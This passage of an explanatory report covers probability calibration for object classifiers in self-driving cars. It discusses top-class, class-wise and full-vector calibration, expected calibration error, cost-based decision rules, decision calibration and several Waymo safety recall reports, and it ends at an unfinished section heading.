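# Why driving decisions need calibrated probabilities for every class

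## What a classifier reports and what it means for the report to be calibrated

To decide how to drive, a self-driving car first has to identify the objects around it, which it does with a classifier. For each object, the classifier returns a probability vector, which has one number per class (car, cyclist, pedestrian, animal and so on) and sums to 1. The class with the highest number is the top class. If the classifier is calibrated, an engineer can take these numbers at face value. Of all the objects it gives a 10% chance of being a pedestrian, about one in ten is a pedestrian. Definitions of calibration differ in how much of the vector they cover, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) found that the most common one covers only the top class.

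### Where the probabilities arise in a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range scanner) collect raw data, and localisation works out where the car is on its map. Perception then finds the surrounding objects, classifies them and estimates their positions and speeds. Tracking, often counted as part of perception, links the detections of each object from frame to frame. Forecasting predicts how each object will move over the next several seconds. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the car's path and speed, and the control module turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

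In perception, class probabilities come from object detectors and segmentation networks. A detector draws a box around each object and attaches a probability vector to the box. A segmentation network assigns a probability vector to every pixel of a camera image. Autoware, an open-source driving system, gives later modules a list of possible classes for each object with a confidence for each class, a separate probability that the object exists, and the object's predicted paths. ROS's *ObjectClassification*, the message format for these classes, has twelve labels, including pedestrian, animal, "hazard", and "over-drivable" for things such as a leaf that a car can safely run over.

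Some new cars work differently. Nebot and Berrio Perez trace a shift since about 2024 towards end-to-end driving, in which one network maps sensor data directly to driving commands. Tesla made the change with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Such a network need not produce class probabilities. Many systems fall between the two designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that the systems it covers keep their internal structure and differ from the older chain mainly because all of it is trained towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned numerical codes. The model also outputs explicit objects and their attributes, partly so that separate software on the car can check the planned path. Waymo does not say there whether those attributes come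 with probabilities.

### Logits, softmax and why a sum of 1 proves little

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K of K classes into a probability vector:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to 1. For three classes, "no creature", "person" and "animal", with logits 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 gives 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. The ranking of the classes is the same and the entries still sum to 1, but the probability of a person drops from about one in nine to less than one in fifty. At most one of the two vectors can match how often people actually appear in such images, and the softmax formula doesn't determine which.

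Softmax also shares out the whole of the probability among the classes on the list. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) imagines a flock of sheep crossing the road in front of a detector trained only on cars and pedestrians. The sheep have to come out as some mixture of car, pedestrian and, where the detector has such a class, background. (Some detectors pass each logit through its own sigmoid function instead, in which case the scores for a box need not sum to 1 at all.)

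Training pushes the numbers towards true frequencies. Networks usually learn by minimising log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct class. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains that if the true proportions for some kind of input are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, reporting exactly those numbers gives the lowest expected loss. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. But this holds for an average over the whole population, and a network learns from a finite sample. Once it has put every training example in the right class, it can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits. Lane gives a version of this as the usual explanation of overconfidence, but also cites work in which even small models with plenty of data are overconfident.

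*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of its day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and prompted most of the current research on calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers, especially those that do not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. It is not clear that the models used in driving have improved in the same way. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) still describes modern 3D object detectors as poorly calibrated, above all when conditions such as heavy rain or snow differ from those in the training data.

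### Three definitions

Weather forecasters worked with calibration long before neural networks existed. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, so forecasts in that range were somewhat too low. This comparison only works for groups of forecasts, because a single forecast of 45% is neither right nor wrong if it rains.

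Definitions of calibration for several classes differ in how they group predictions. Below, Y is the true class, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and p_k is its entry for class k.

Top-class calibration groups inputs by their highest probability:

P(Y = top class | highest probability) = highest probability

A classifier can be calibrated in the sense that, among all inputs whose highest probability is, for example, 0.8, the predicted class is right 80% of the time, counting all predicted classes together. This property is usually called "confidence calibration" in the literature, but sometimes just "calibration", which has caused a good deal of confusion.

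Class-wise calibration takes one class at a time:

P(Y = k | p_k) = p_k, for every class k

To test whether a classifier is calibrated for people, an engineer collects every input to which it assigns a 0.1 probability of being a person, whatever probabilities it gives the other classes, and checks whether one in ten of those inputs is a person. The probability must also match the observed frequency at every other value and for every other class.

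Full-vector calibration groups inputs only if they received the same vector from beginning to end:

P(Y = · | p) = p

The dot stands for each class in turn. For example, among all inputs that received 0.9 for no creature, 0.1 for person and 0 for animal, 90% contain no creature, 10% contain a person and none contains an animal. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) calls this auto-calibration. It is the strongest notion of calibration that uses only forecasts and outcomes, and it is very hard to check with more than two classes.

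A classifier with full-vector calibration also has class-wise and top-class calibration. With three or more classes, a classifier can have both of these without full-vector calibration. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a three-class example in which none of the classifier's six predicted probability vectors matches the actual class frequencies. Class-wise calibration does not guarantee top-class calibration either. Silva Filho and colleagues construct forty inputs on which each class is calibrated separately, but among the twenty whose highest predicted probability is 0.4, the predicted class is correct only seven times, or 35%.

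With two classes, the second probability is 1 minus the first, so class-wise and full-vector calibration are the same. Top-class calibration is still strictly weaker, as Resin and colleagues point out in correcting Vaicenavicius and colleagues and, later, Silva Filho and colleagues, who state that all three coincide. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example that shows why, adapted here from diseases to pedestrians. Suppose a classifier predicts "pedestrian" with probability 0.6 for half of its inputs and "not a pedestrian" with probability 0.6 for the other half. Its "pedestrian" predictions are right 20% of the time, and its "not a pedestrian" predictions are always right. Across both halves, its predictions are right 60% of the time, so it is top-class calibrated. Yet only 20% of the objects given a pedestrian probability of 0.6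 are pedestrians, and none of those given 0.4 are.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) traces it to work by Naeini and colleagues in 2015, and Guo and colleagues made it popular. Since two inputs hardly ever receive exactly the same highest probability, the method sorts the n test inputs into bins, typically ten or more ranges such as 0.5 to 0.6. In each bin b, which holds n_b inputs, it compares the average highest probability (the confidence) with the share of correct predictions (the accuracy):

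ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

An ECE of 0.03 means that stated confidence and accuracy differ by three percentage points on average. Each bin is weighted by the number of inputs in it, so the fullest bins dominate the average. When Gupta and Ramdas tested a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, nearly 92% of the test images fell into the bin for confidence from 0.9 to 1. The ECE of such a model is a poor measure of its calibration at lower confidence.

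The measure also pools all predicted classes within a bin, so errors in opposite directions cancel. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the same classifier had an average confidence of 0.545 and an accuracy very close to that. But its predictions of one class in that bin were right about 20% of the time, and its predictions of another were right about 90% of the time.

Detectors need an adapted version of the calibration error, because a predicted box may correspond to no real object. Beemelmanns and colleagues compare the confidence in each bin with precision, the fraction of predicted boxes that match a true object closely enough in position. They compute the error for each class separately and then average over the classes, because otherwise the most frequent classes in their driving data would dominate the result. The error covers only boxes the detector produced, so it leaves out any pedestrian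 for whom the detector produced no box.

### The person and the animal

Vaicenavicius and colleagues, two of whom worked at the car-safety supplier Veoneer, give a short example of what a test of the top class leaves out. A classifier looks at images that contain one living creature or none, and chooses between "no creature", "person" and "animal". For the same image, one classifier returns

no creature 0.9, person 0.1, animal 0

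and another returns

no creature 0.9, person 0, animal 0.1.

Both outputs have "no creature" as the top class, with probability 0.9, so any test that uses only the top class can't distinguish them. But if the numbers were true probabilities, a car might have good reason to drive differently in the two cases, because pedestrians and animals behave differently near a road and different driving norms apply around them.

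The paper calls the example simplistic, and it shows only that the classifier's ECE would stay the same if the person and animal entries were swapped in every vector where "no creature" has the highest probability. Whether the swap would change what the car does depends on the costs attached to each action. A class-wise test could expose the swap, so the example alone does not justify checking full vectors.

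Low entries can matter in real detectors too. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* shows a photograph of a giraffe for which the detector ranks "background" just above "giraffe". Software that reads only the top class would miss the giraffe. For driving, *Calibrating the Full Predictive Class Distribution of 3D Object Detectors* (Schröder, Schlüter and Lienkamp, 2025) argues that developers should calibrate the secondary classes as well as the dominant one.

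### Calibrated and useless

Calibration is a different property from accuracy. A classifier that always names the right class, but with a probability of 0.7, has perfect accuracy and an ECE of 0.3. The opposite case, a calibrated classifier that cannot tell the classes apart, is more troubling. Suppose that 70% of the objects a vehicle encounters are cars, 20% are pedestrians and 10% are cyclists, and that a classifier returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for every object. Every input receives the same vector, and the classes occur in exactly those proportions, so the classifier satisfies all three definitions and has an ECE of zero.

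Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove a general result that includes this case. If inputs are sorted into groups by any rule, and a classifier reports for each input the class frequencies in its group, that classifier has full-vector calibration. Putting every input into one group gives the constant classifier above. Giving each distinct input its own group gives the ideal classifier, which reports the true probability of each class given everything the sensors recorded. Sorting by height alone would give a classifier between these two, calibrated but unable to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian of the same height.

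Proper scoring rules measure both qualities at once, and their scores can be split into two parts. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten inputs and three classes, using the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability vector and the true outcome. The average score is 0.71. Of this, 0.19 is calibration loss, the gap between the vectors and the frequencies with which classes occurred among inputs that received them. The other 0.52 is refinement loss, which arises because inputs of different classes received the same vector. Recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's output probabilities with held-out data, could in principle reduce the calibration loss to zero. But it gives inputs that share a vector the same new vector, so reducing the refinement loss takes a better model or better sensors.

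## How a probability vector becomes an action

A probability vector describes what may be in the road, and the planner still has to turn it into a path and a speed. The standard method in decision theory adds a cost table, which gives a loss for each pair of true class and action. For each action, the planner averages the losses over the classes, weighting each class by its probability. It then takes the action with the lowest average:

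chosen action = the action a with the smallest Σ_k p_k · cost(k, a)

The sum is the expected cost of action a. If the classifier has full-vector calibration, the sum also equals the action's actual average cost across all inputs with that vector. Choosing the action with the smallest sum then gives the lowest average cost that any rule based on the same vectors can achieve.

### The costs behind the top class

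Most segmentation software doesn't use a cost table. Its "action" is to label each pixel with the most probable class. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, show that this is the same as applying the expected-cost rule with a table in which a right label costs nothing and every wrong label costs the same amount, λ. Labelling a pixel as class i then has an expected cost of λ(1 − p_i), since 1 − p_i is the total probability of all the other classes. This cost is smallest for the class with the largest p_i.

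Software that keeps only the most probable class implicitly treats mistaking a person for road as no worse than mistaking road for a person. Chan and colleagues object that an unnecessary emergency stop does much less harm than overlooking someone on the street.

### A worked example

Vaicenavicius and colleagues compared two probability vectors. Both give "no creature" 0.9, but one puts the remaining 0.1 on "person" and the other puts it on "animal". The two vectors show how unequal losses affect the choice of action. The losses below are invented for illustration, and "nothing" means "no creature".

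| Action | Nothing | Person | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 1000 | 100 |
| Slow down | 2 | 400 | 20 |
| Brake hard | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Braking hard has a loss of 20 whatever is ahead, because it jolts the passengers and a car behind may rear-end the vehicle. The table assumes hard braking always prevents the collision ahead.

For the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0), keeping speed has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1000 = 100. Slowing has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 400 = 41.8, and braking has one of 20, so the planner brakes. For (0.9, 0, 0.1), the expected losses are 10, 3.8 and 20 in the same order, so the planner slows down. A planner that used only the top class would treat "nothing" as certain and keep its speed both times, with expected losses of 100 and 10.

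Suppose the classifier returns the second vector for a group of inputs where the first is true. The planner slows the car down and predicts an average cost of 3.8, but the actual average is 41.8. Hard braking would have had a cost of 20, so the regret is 21.8 per encounter. If the classifier instead returns the first vector when the second is true, the car brakes hard for animals it only needed to slow down for. The regret is then 16.2 per encounter, but the predicted cost of 20 is correct because hard braking has the same cost whatever is there. An engineer who only compared predicted and actual costs would catch the first error and miss the second.

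An overconfident classifier can change the action without changing the order of the classes. In the earlier softmax example, doubling the logits lowered the probability of a person from 0.114 to 0.018. With these costs, hard braking has the lower expected cost under the original probabilities (20, against about 48 for slowing), but slowing has the lower expected cost after the logits are doubled (about 9, against 20).

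### Regions of the probability triangle

Any vector over three classes is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, and points near a corner give that class a high probability. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates*, by O'Brien, Gupta and Gray (2008), describes how a cost table divides this triangle into regions, one for each choice. Two actions border each other where their expected costs are equal. Expected cost is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so the border is a straight line. (With more than three classes it is a flat surface.)

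The simplest place to see the borders is the edge of the triangle where "animal" has probability zero. If p is the probability of a person, the expected costs are:

- keep speed: 1000p
- slow down: 2(1 − p) + 400p = 2 + 398p
- brake hard: 20

Slowing has a lower expected loss than keeping speed when 1000p exceeds 2 + 398p, or when p is above 2/602 (about 0.33%). Braking has a lower expected loss than slowing when 2 + 398p exceeds 20, or when p is above 18/398 (about 4.5%). "Nothing" remains the top class until p reaches 50%, so the planner goes from full speed to hard braking while the top class stays the same. At both thresholds the highest probability is above 0.95, so an ECE with ten equal bins would put vectors on either side of them into the same bin.

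Animals give different thresholds. If "person" has probability zero, slowing has a lower expected cost than keeping speed once the probability of an animal exceeds 2/82, or about 2.4%. Hard braking never has a lower expected cost than slowing, since both cost 20 even when an animal is certain. In the full triangle, with a for the probability of an animal, the planner keeps its speed where 602p + 82a is below 2, and brakes where 398p + 18a is above 18. The region for keeping speed is at the "nothing" corner and covers less than 0.01% of the triangle's area, but a good classifier would still put most stretches of empty road there.

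Each threshold on the person edge is a ratio. Compared with slowing, braking has a cost that is 18 higher if the road is empty and 380 lower if a person is there, so the threshold is 18/(18 + 380). The choice depends only on differences in cost between actions. O'Brien and colleagues prove that it stays the same if every cost is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same amount is added to the cost of every action for one true class. Adding 500 to the cost of every action when a person is there would therefore not make the car more careful.

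O'Brien and colleagues also show why errors in the probabilities can go unnoticed under equal costs. They built a problem with three equally common classes and a classifier that counted the same evidence twice, which made its probabilities too extreme. These errors changed none of the choices under equal costs but many under unequal costs. The same happened with a second classifier that had the opposite fault, pulling every estimate towards the overall class frequencies. These are small constructed problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in traffic. They show that a classifier can pass every test of its top choice and still have probabilities too inaccurate for another cost table.

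### When the planner needs less than the whole vector

With two fixed actions and one fixed cost table, the planner only needs one number. To choose between slowing and braking in the example, it can subtract the expected cost of braking from that of slowing:

380 · p_person − 18 · p_nothing

If the result is positive, the planner brakes. The animal entry drops out of the calculation because slowing and braking are equally bad when an animal is there. An engineer could calibrate only this result and ignore the rest of the vector.

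Each further action adds at most one more sum. Three actions need two sums, which in the example is no fewer numbers than the vector itself, since two numbers determine a three-class vector. With the twelve labels in ROS's message format, three actions would still need only two sums, while the vector would have eleven entries that can vary freely. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, prove a related result for any single table with K actions. They start from a classifier that has decision calibration for all tables with K actions, meaning that predicted and incurred costs agree on average. From it they can build a classifier that uses at most K different vectors, has full-vector calibration and leads to the same decisions. One way is to replace all the vectors that lead to the same action with their average. The three-action table would need only three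 vectors: one each for keeping speed, slowing and braking.

O'Brien and colleagues leave the probabilities uncorrected and instead use labelled data to shift the boundaries between choices until the total cost is as low as they can make it. They report that, for two classes, choosing the threshold from data is equivalent to recalibrating the probabilities with isotonic regression, a common method, and then applying the theoretical threshold. A team with one decision to make, at costs that never change, may therefore have little reason to calibrate.

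In traffic, the cost of an action depends on speed and distance as well as the true class, whereas Zhao and colleagues assume that it depends only on the true class and the action. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes measuring the severity of a collision by the car's speed at impact. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), severity depends on the speeds of both vehicles, the angle between them and the parts that collide. Costs can also vary within an image. In *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues write the rule with a separate cost for each pixel position.

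Suppose the car in the example is moving slowly, and the costs for a person fall from 1000, 400 and 20 to 200, 60 and 20. The vector (0.9, 0.1, 0) now gives expected costs of 20, 7.8 and 20, so the planner slows where it would have braked at the higher speed. The threshold for slowing rises from 0.33% to 1.4%, and the threshold for braking from 4.5% to 31%. At speeds in between, the braking threshold could lie anywhere between those two values, so a person probability that is accurate only around 4.5% would be good enough at only one speed. Distance has a similar effect, because a car that is still far from the object can slow a little, observe the object again and decide later.

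The other complication is that several modules read the same class probabilities, and a forecaster uses them differently than a planner does. Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where one company sells a skin disease classifier to many hospitals. The hospitals have different treatments and losses, and even a single hospital's options change over time. A supplier who doesn't know the loss tables can't work out which weighted sums to get right. The main argument for full-vector calibration is that it covers every table at once. It may still be more than a car needs if its engineers can list in advance the tables its modules will use.

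### Who sets the costs

The numbers in a cost table determine how many false alarms are considered worth accepting to avoid hitting one person. Chan and colleagues, who include a philosopher of science and engineers from Volkswagen, argue that setting these costs is an ethical choice, and that picking the most probable class is one too, even if it seems mathematically natural. They compare three tables. The "robotistic" table has equal costs, the "altruistic" table gives priority to everyone in traffic, above all pedestrians, and the "egoistic" table gives priority to the passenger's safety and comfort. Depending on the table, the same network found between 70% and 99.8% of the pixels showing people in the road area ahead. Chan and colleagues chose the costs ad hoc, in powers of ten, and do not claim that the tables accurately represent altruistic and egoistic attitudes.

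The paper sets out several ways to justify a cost table but does not choose one. One is to start from a rule, such as the 2017 statement by Germany's ethics commission on automated driving that the "protection of individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations". Chan and colleagues suggest that, read strictly, this could mean a cost function that never lets the network mistake a human for something else. That seems unworkable, because softmax gives every class a probability above zero, so if missing a person had infinite cost, the network would have to label every pixel "person". Any usable table therefore puts a finite cost on missing someone. A designer can instead compare how many people the network misses and how many false alarms it raises with each table. Opinion polls are another option, but Chan and colleagues note that answers to crash dilemmas differ strongly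 between cultures.

For now the decision falls mainly to the vehicle's designer, according to Tolksdorf and colleagues. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found no safety standard that defines safety in a form a designer could put into a cost function. It names ISO 26262 and SOTIF, two of the main standards for road vehicles, as lacking such a definition. Researchers have proposed their own formulas. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) adds up three terms, which concern total risk (the Bayes principle), differences in risk between people (equality) and the risk to the worst-off person (maximin). Someone still has to choose a weight for each term. The paper treats all road users equally, though it notes that a designer could give more protection to vulnerable ones such as pedestrians.

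Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three planners in 683 simulated traffic scenarios. The first minimised only the risk to its own car, the second only the risk to other road users, and the third the average of the two. Compared with the first planner, the third lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22% and raised the risk to its own car by 7% to 9%. The second planner had the highest total risk because it put its own car at so much risk. The other vehicles in these simulations followed fixed paths and never reacted, so the percentages may not carry over to real roads. Still, the results suggest that protecting passengers may conflict less with protecting other road users than the labels "egoistic" and "altruistic" imply.

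Either the perception network or the planner can apply the costs. Chan and colleagues apply them when the network labels each pixel, and leave open how this affects later steps such as path planning. If later modules receive only those labels, the planner can't adjust the costs for speed or distance. If perception already leans towards "person" and the planner also gives people extra weight, the car allows for the same danger twice. Passing on the whole vector and applying the costs once, in the planner, avoids both problems, but then the planner depends on the vector being right.

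### Right probabilities, wrong costs

Calibration doesn't correct errors in the cost table. Suppose someone in the example enters the cost of slowing for a person as 40 instead of 400, and the classifier returns the correct probabilities, (0.9, 0.1, 0). Slowing now appears to cost 5.8, so the planner slows down. The real average cost is 41.8, which is 21.8 more than braking. This regret is the same as when the costs were right but the classifier assigned the probability of a person to "animal".

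Mistakes of this kind were common in research on learned driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions, which are cost functions with the sign reversed. For nine published systems, they could compare the reward for a drive that ends in a crash halfway with the reward for never leaving the parking space. Seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher. They also calculated the crash rate above which each function would score staying parked higher than driving. Even for the most cautious function, that rate was 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine systems was for a racing game, and the results don't show what cost functions commercial robotaxis use. All eight research teams that described their process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

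One defence of low crash penalties is that an untrained driving system facing a high one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a system that already drives better, or raise the penalty gradually during training. Designers can also adapt Knox and colleagues' method to check any cost table, by converting it into probabilities that people can judge. Under the illustrative table, a car can keep its speed when the chance of a person ahead is 1 in 400, and many people would reject the table for that reason alone.

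Public reports on real cars seldom separate errors in class probabilities from errors in the losses assigned to outcomes. In May 2024 a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed, with no passengers and no injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator and covering 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision: the perception system "assigned a low damage score to the object", the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. The name "damage score" suggests an estimate of how bad a collision would be, which is closer to a loss than to a class probability. But the report doesn't define the term, and its field for the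 cause of the defect reads "not reported". Waymo changed both the software and the map in response.

A flood in April 2026 more closely matches the choice between slowing and stopping. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing was the wrong action, but the report gives no cause. The car may have assigned too low a probability to deep water or too low a penalty to driving into it, or its planner may not have compared penalties in this way at all.

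Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in June, covers cars that drove into freeway construction zones. According to the report, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. In November, Waymo issued a further recall over closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Better class probabilities might help a car that fails to recognise a construction zone, but would not help one that recognises the zone and ranks it below other hazards.

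## What weaker forms of calibration let through

Because full-vector calibration is hard to check, developers usually test calibration only for the top class or for each class separately. A classifier can pass both tests perfectly and still lead a car to make worse decisions than it would make without the classifier.

### Six vectors that pass both tests

The three-class example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues shows how this happens. Their classifier returns six different vectors, each equally often. The paper numbers its classes, but this report names them "person", "animal" and "nothing" to make the example a driving problem. Each row of the table is a group of inputs that receive the same vector, and all triples are in the order person, animal, nothing.

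| Group | Predicted vector | True class frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| B | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) |
| C | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| D | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
| E | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) |
| F | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |

The classifier has class-wise calibration because its errors for people and animals cancel within pairs of groups, and its probability of "nothing" is right in every group. For example, groups A and B both receive a person probability of 0.1. People make up 20% of group A and none of group B, which is 10% of the two groups together. Groups C and D receive 0.3, and the true figures of 20% and 40% average to 30%. Groups E and F receive 0.6, and 70% and 50% average to 60%.

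It also has top-class calibration, so its ECE is zero. The highest probability is 0.6 in all six groups, and the top class is right 60%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 70% and 50% of the time, or 60% on average.

Stricter tests of the top class miss the errors too. Gupta and Ramdas recommend grouping inputs by both the predicted class and its probability, so that errors for different predicted classes can't cancel out. For four image classifiers, the error they measured this way was often two to three times the usual ECE. But the six-vector classifier also passes this test, because its predictions of "person", "animal" and "nothing" are each right 60% of the time.

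Resin and colleagues suggest a practical combination of three checks: top-class calibration, whether each predicted class is the most common one among the inputs that receive that prediction, and whether the average probability of each class matches its overall frequency. They expect this to be enough for the vast majority of applications, although they note that nobody has yet tried it in practice. The six-vector classifier passes all three checks.

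### What the errors cost

Suppose keeping speed has a loss of 100 if a person is ahead, 10 if an animal is and 0 if nothing is, while braking always has a loss of 15. The expected loss from keeping speed in group A is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 13. The table compares the predicted losses with the actual averages.

| Group | Predicted cost of keeping speed | Actual cost of keeping speed |
|---|---|---|
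| A | 13 | 22 |
| B | 16 | 7 |
| C | 31 | 22 |
| D | 36 | 45 |
| E | 61 | 70 |
| F | 63 | 54 |

The planner keeps its speed only in group A, the one group where the predicted cost is below 15. It predicts an average cost of (13 + 5 × 15)/6 = 14.67 per encounter, but the actual average is (22 + 5 × 15)/6 = 16.17. A car that always braked would have an average cost of 15, so for this decision using the classifier is worse than having none.

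Its outputs still contain useful information. Keeping speed only in group B would give an average loss of (7 + 5 × 15)/6 = 13.67, so the regret is 2.5 per encounter.

The class-wise test for people pools groups A and B because both have the same person probability. The planner separates them because group B has a higher animal probability and so a higher expected cost. It therefore keeps its speed only in group A, which contains all the people. This problem arises because the cost table gives weight to two classes at once. If the table gave no weight to hitting an animal, the planner would keep its speed in both groups and the errors would cancel, so the predicted and actual averages would both be 13.33.

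Vaicenavicius and colleagues designed their example to show that such a classifier can exist, so it gives little evidence of how often trained networks behave this way. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) provide some evidence from a real image classifier with 1,000 classes in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*. They compared five recalibration methods, and isotonic regression gave the lowest class-wise error. They also measured the largest gap between predicted and actual payoff over two kinds of task, those that concern a single class and those that depend on whether the true class is among the K most probable. Isotonic regression had the highest error of the five methods on this measure, at 0.054, compared with 0.022 for the best method and 0.124 for the uncorrected classifier. The two measures may disagree partly because the class-wise error is an average over 1,000 classes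 and the other measure is a worst case. Still, a developer who chose a method by its class-wise error would have picked the worst of the five for these tasks.

### Two guarantees for a decision-maker

Zhao and colleagues start from what someone who acts on a classifier's output would want to know. They name two guarantees:

- **No regret:** choosing the action with the lowest expected cost works at least as well as the other decision rules under consideration.
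- **Accurate loss estimation:** the average cost predicted from the vectors equals the average cost incurred.

The six-vector classifier gives neither guarantee for the table above, because always braking has a lower cost and the predicted cost is 1.5 too low. An accurate forecast of cost is most useful when the true outcome is learned late or never. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that can't follow up all its patients. Similarly, a car that brakes for a distant shape may never identify it.

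Decision calibration provides both guarantees for a stated set of cost tables. For a table c, let a_c(p) be the action with the lowest expected cost under the vector p. A classifier has decision calibration for the set if, for any two tables c and d in it that have the same actions,

average of Σ_k p_k · c(k, a_d(p)) = average of c(Y, a_d(p))

Both averages are over all inputs, and Y is the true class. Table d chooses the action, and table c gives its loss. An engineer can compute the left side from the vectors alone but needs the true classes to compute the right side. If c and d are the same table, the equation is the guarantee of accurate loss estimation.

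The no-regret guarantee follows from using the equation twice, with every cost taken from table c:

actual cost of a_c = predicted cost of a_c ≤ predicted cost of a_d = actual cost of a_d

The inequality holds because a_c has the lowest predicted cost for every vector. So if the set includes a table that would make the car always brake, the planner's own choices can't have a higher average cost than always braking.

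The comparison covers only rules that come from tables in the set. Groups A and B have the same probability of a person, but group B has a higher probability of an animal and a lower probability of "nothing". A table that led the car to brake in group A and keep its speed in group B would therefore have to make braking more worthwhile on an empty road than in front of an animal. A guarantee for all sensible tables would not cover that rule, even though the rule has the lowest loss in the example. Both guarantees apply to averages over many encounters, not to any single encounter.

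### Which decisions each form of calibration serves

Zhao and colleagues prove that each of the three usual forms of calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for a particular set of tables.

Top-class calibration corresponds to tasks in which the decision-maker either names a class or abstains. A correct name has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of β. The set contains one loss table for every β between 0 and 1. Naming the top class has an expected loss of 1 minus its probability, so the best choice depends only on that probability. The decision-maker should name the class if the probability is above 1 − β and abstain otherwise. The predicted loss of this choice is correct for every β exactly when the top class is right as often as its average probability among the cases above every threshold, which is the same as top-class calibration.

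Class-wise calibration corresponds to yes-or-no questions about one class, again with the option to abstain. Suppose the question is "is this a person?" and the loss is 1 for abstaining, 5 for a false yes and 20 for a false no. If p is the probability of a person, the expected loss is 5(1 − p) for answering yes and 20p for answering no. The best choice is therefore yes when p is above 0.8, no when it is below 0.05 and abstaining in between. Other losses move the two thresholds, and the set contains loss tables for every class. The loss in these tables doesn't depend on which of the remaining classes is present, so a false yes has the same loss for an animal as for an empty road.

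Full-vector calibration corresponds to the set of all cost tables. One direction of the proof follows because this calibration makes each action's average cost equal its predicted cost among inputs that share a predicted vector. The actual and predicted costs therefore also match on average across all vectors.

For the other direction, Zhao and colleagues use a table whose actions are themselves probability vectors, each scored by its log-loss. Since log-loss is a proper scoring rule, reporting p itself minimizes the expected loss, so the chosen action reveals the entire vector. A second table can assign a loss to any combination of reported vector and true class. Suppose it assigns 1 if the reported vector is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and a person is there, and 0 in every other case. In group A the predicted loss is 0.1 and the actual loss is 0.2. A table like this can expose any mismatch between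 a vector and its class frequencies, so a classifier with decision calibration for all tables must have full-vector calibration.

That proof relies on a decision with infinitely many actions, but a planner that chooses between a few speeds needs only a weaker form of calibration. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit the set to tables with at most a fixed number of actions, and give a recalibration algorithm for it that needs far less data than full-vector calibration. Even a limit of two actions is demanding, because the set then includes every possible table for keeping speed or braking, and the six-vector classifier fails on one of them.

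### Calibrating for one known table

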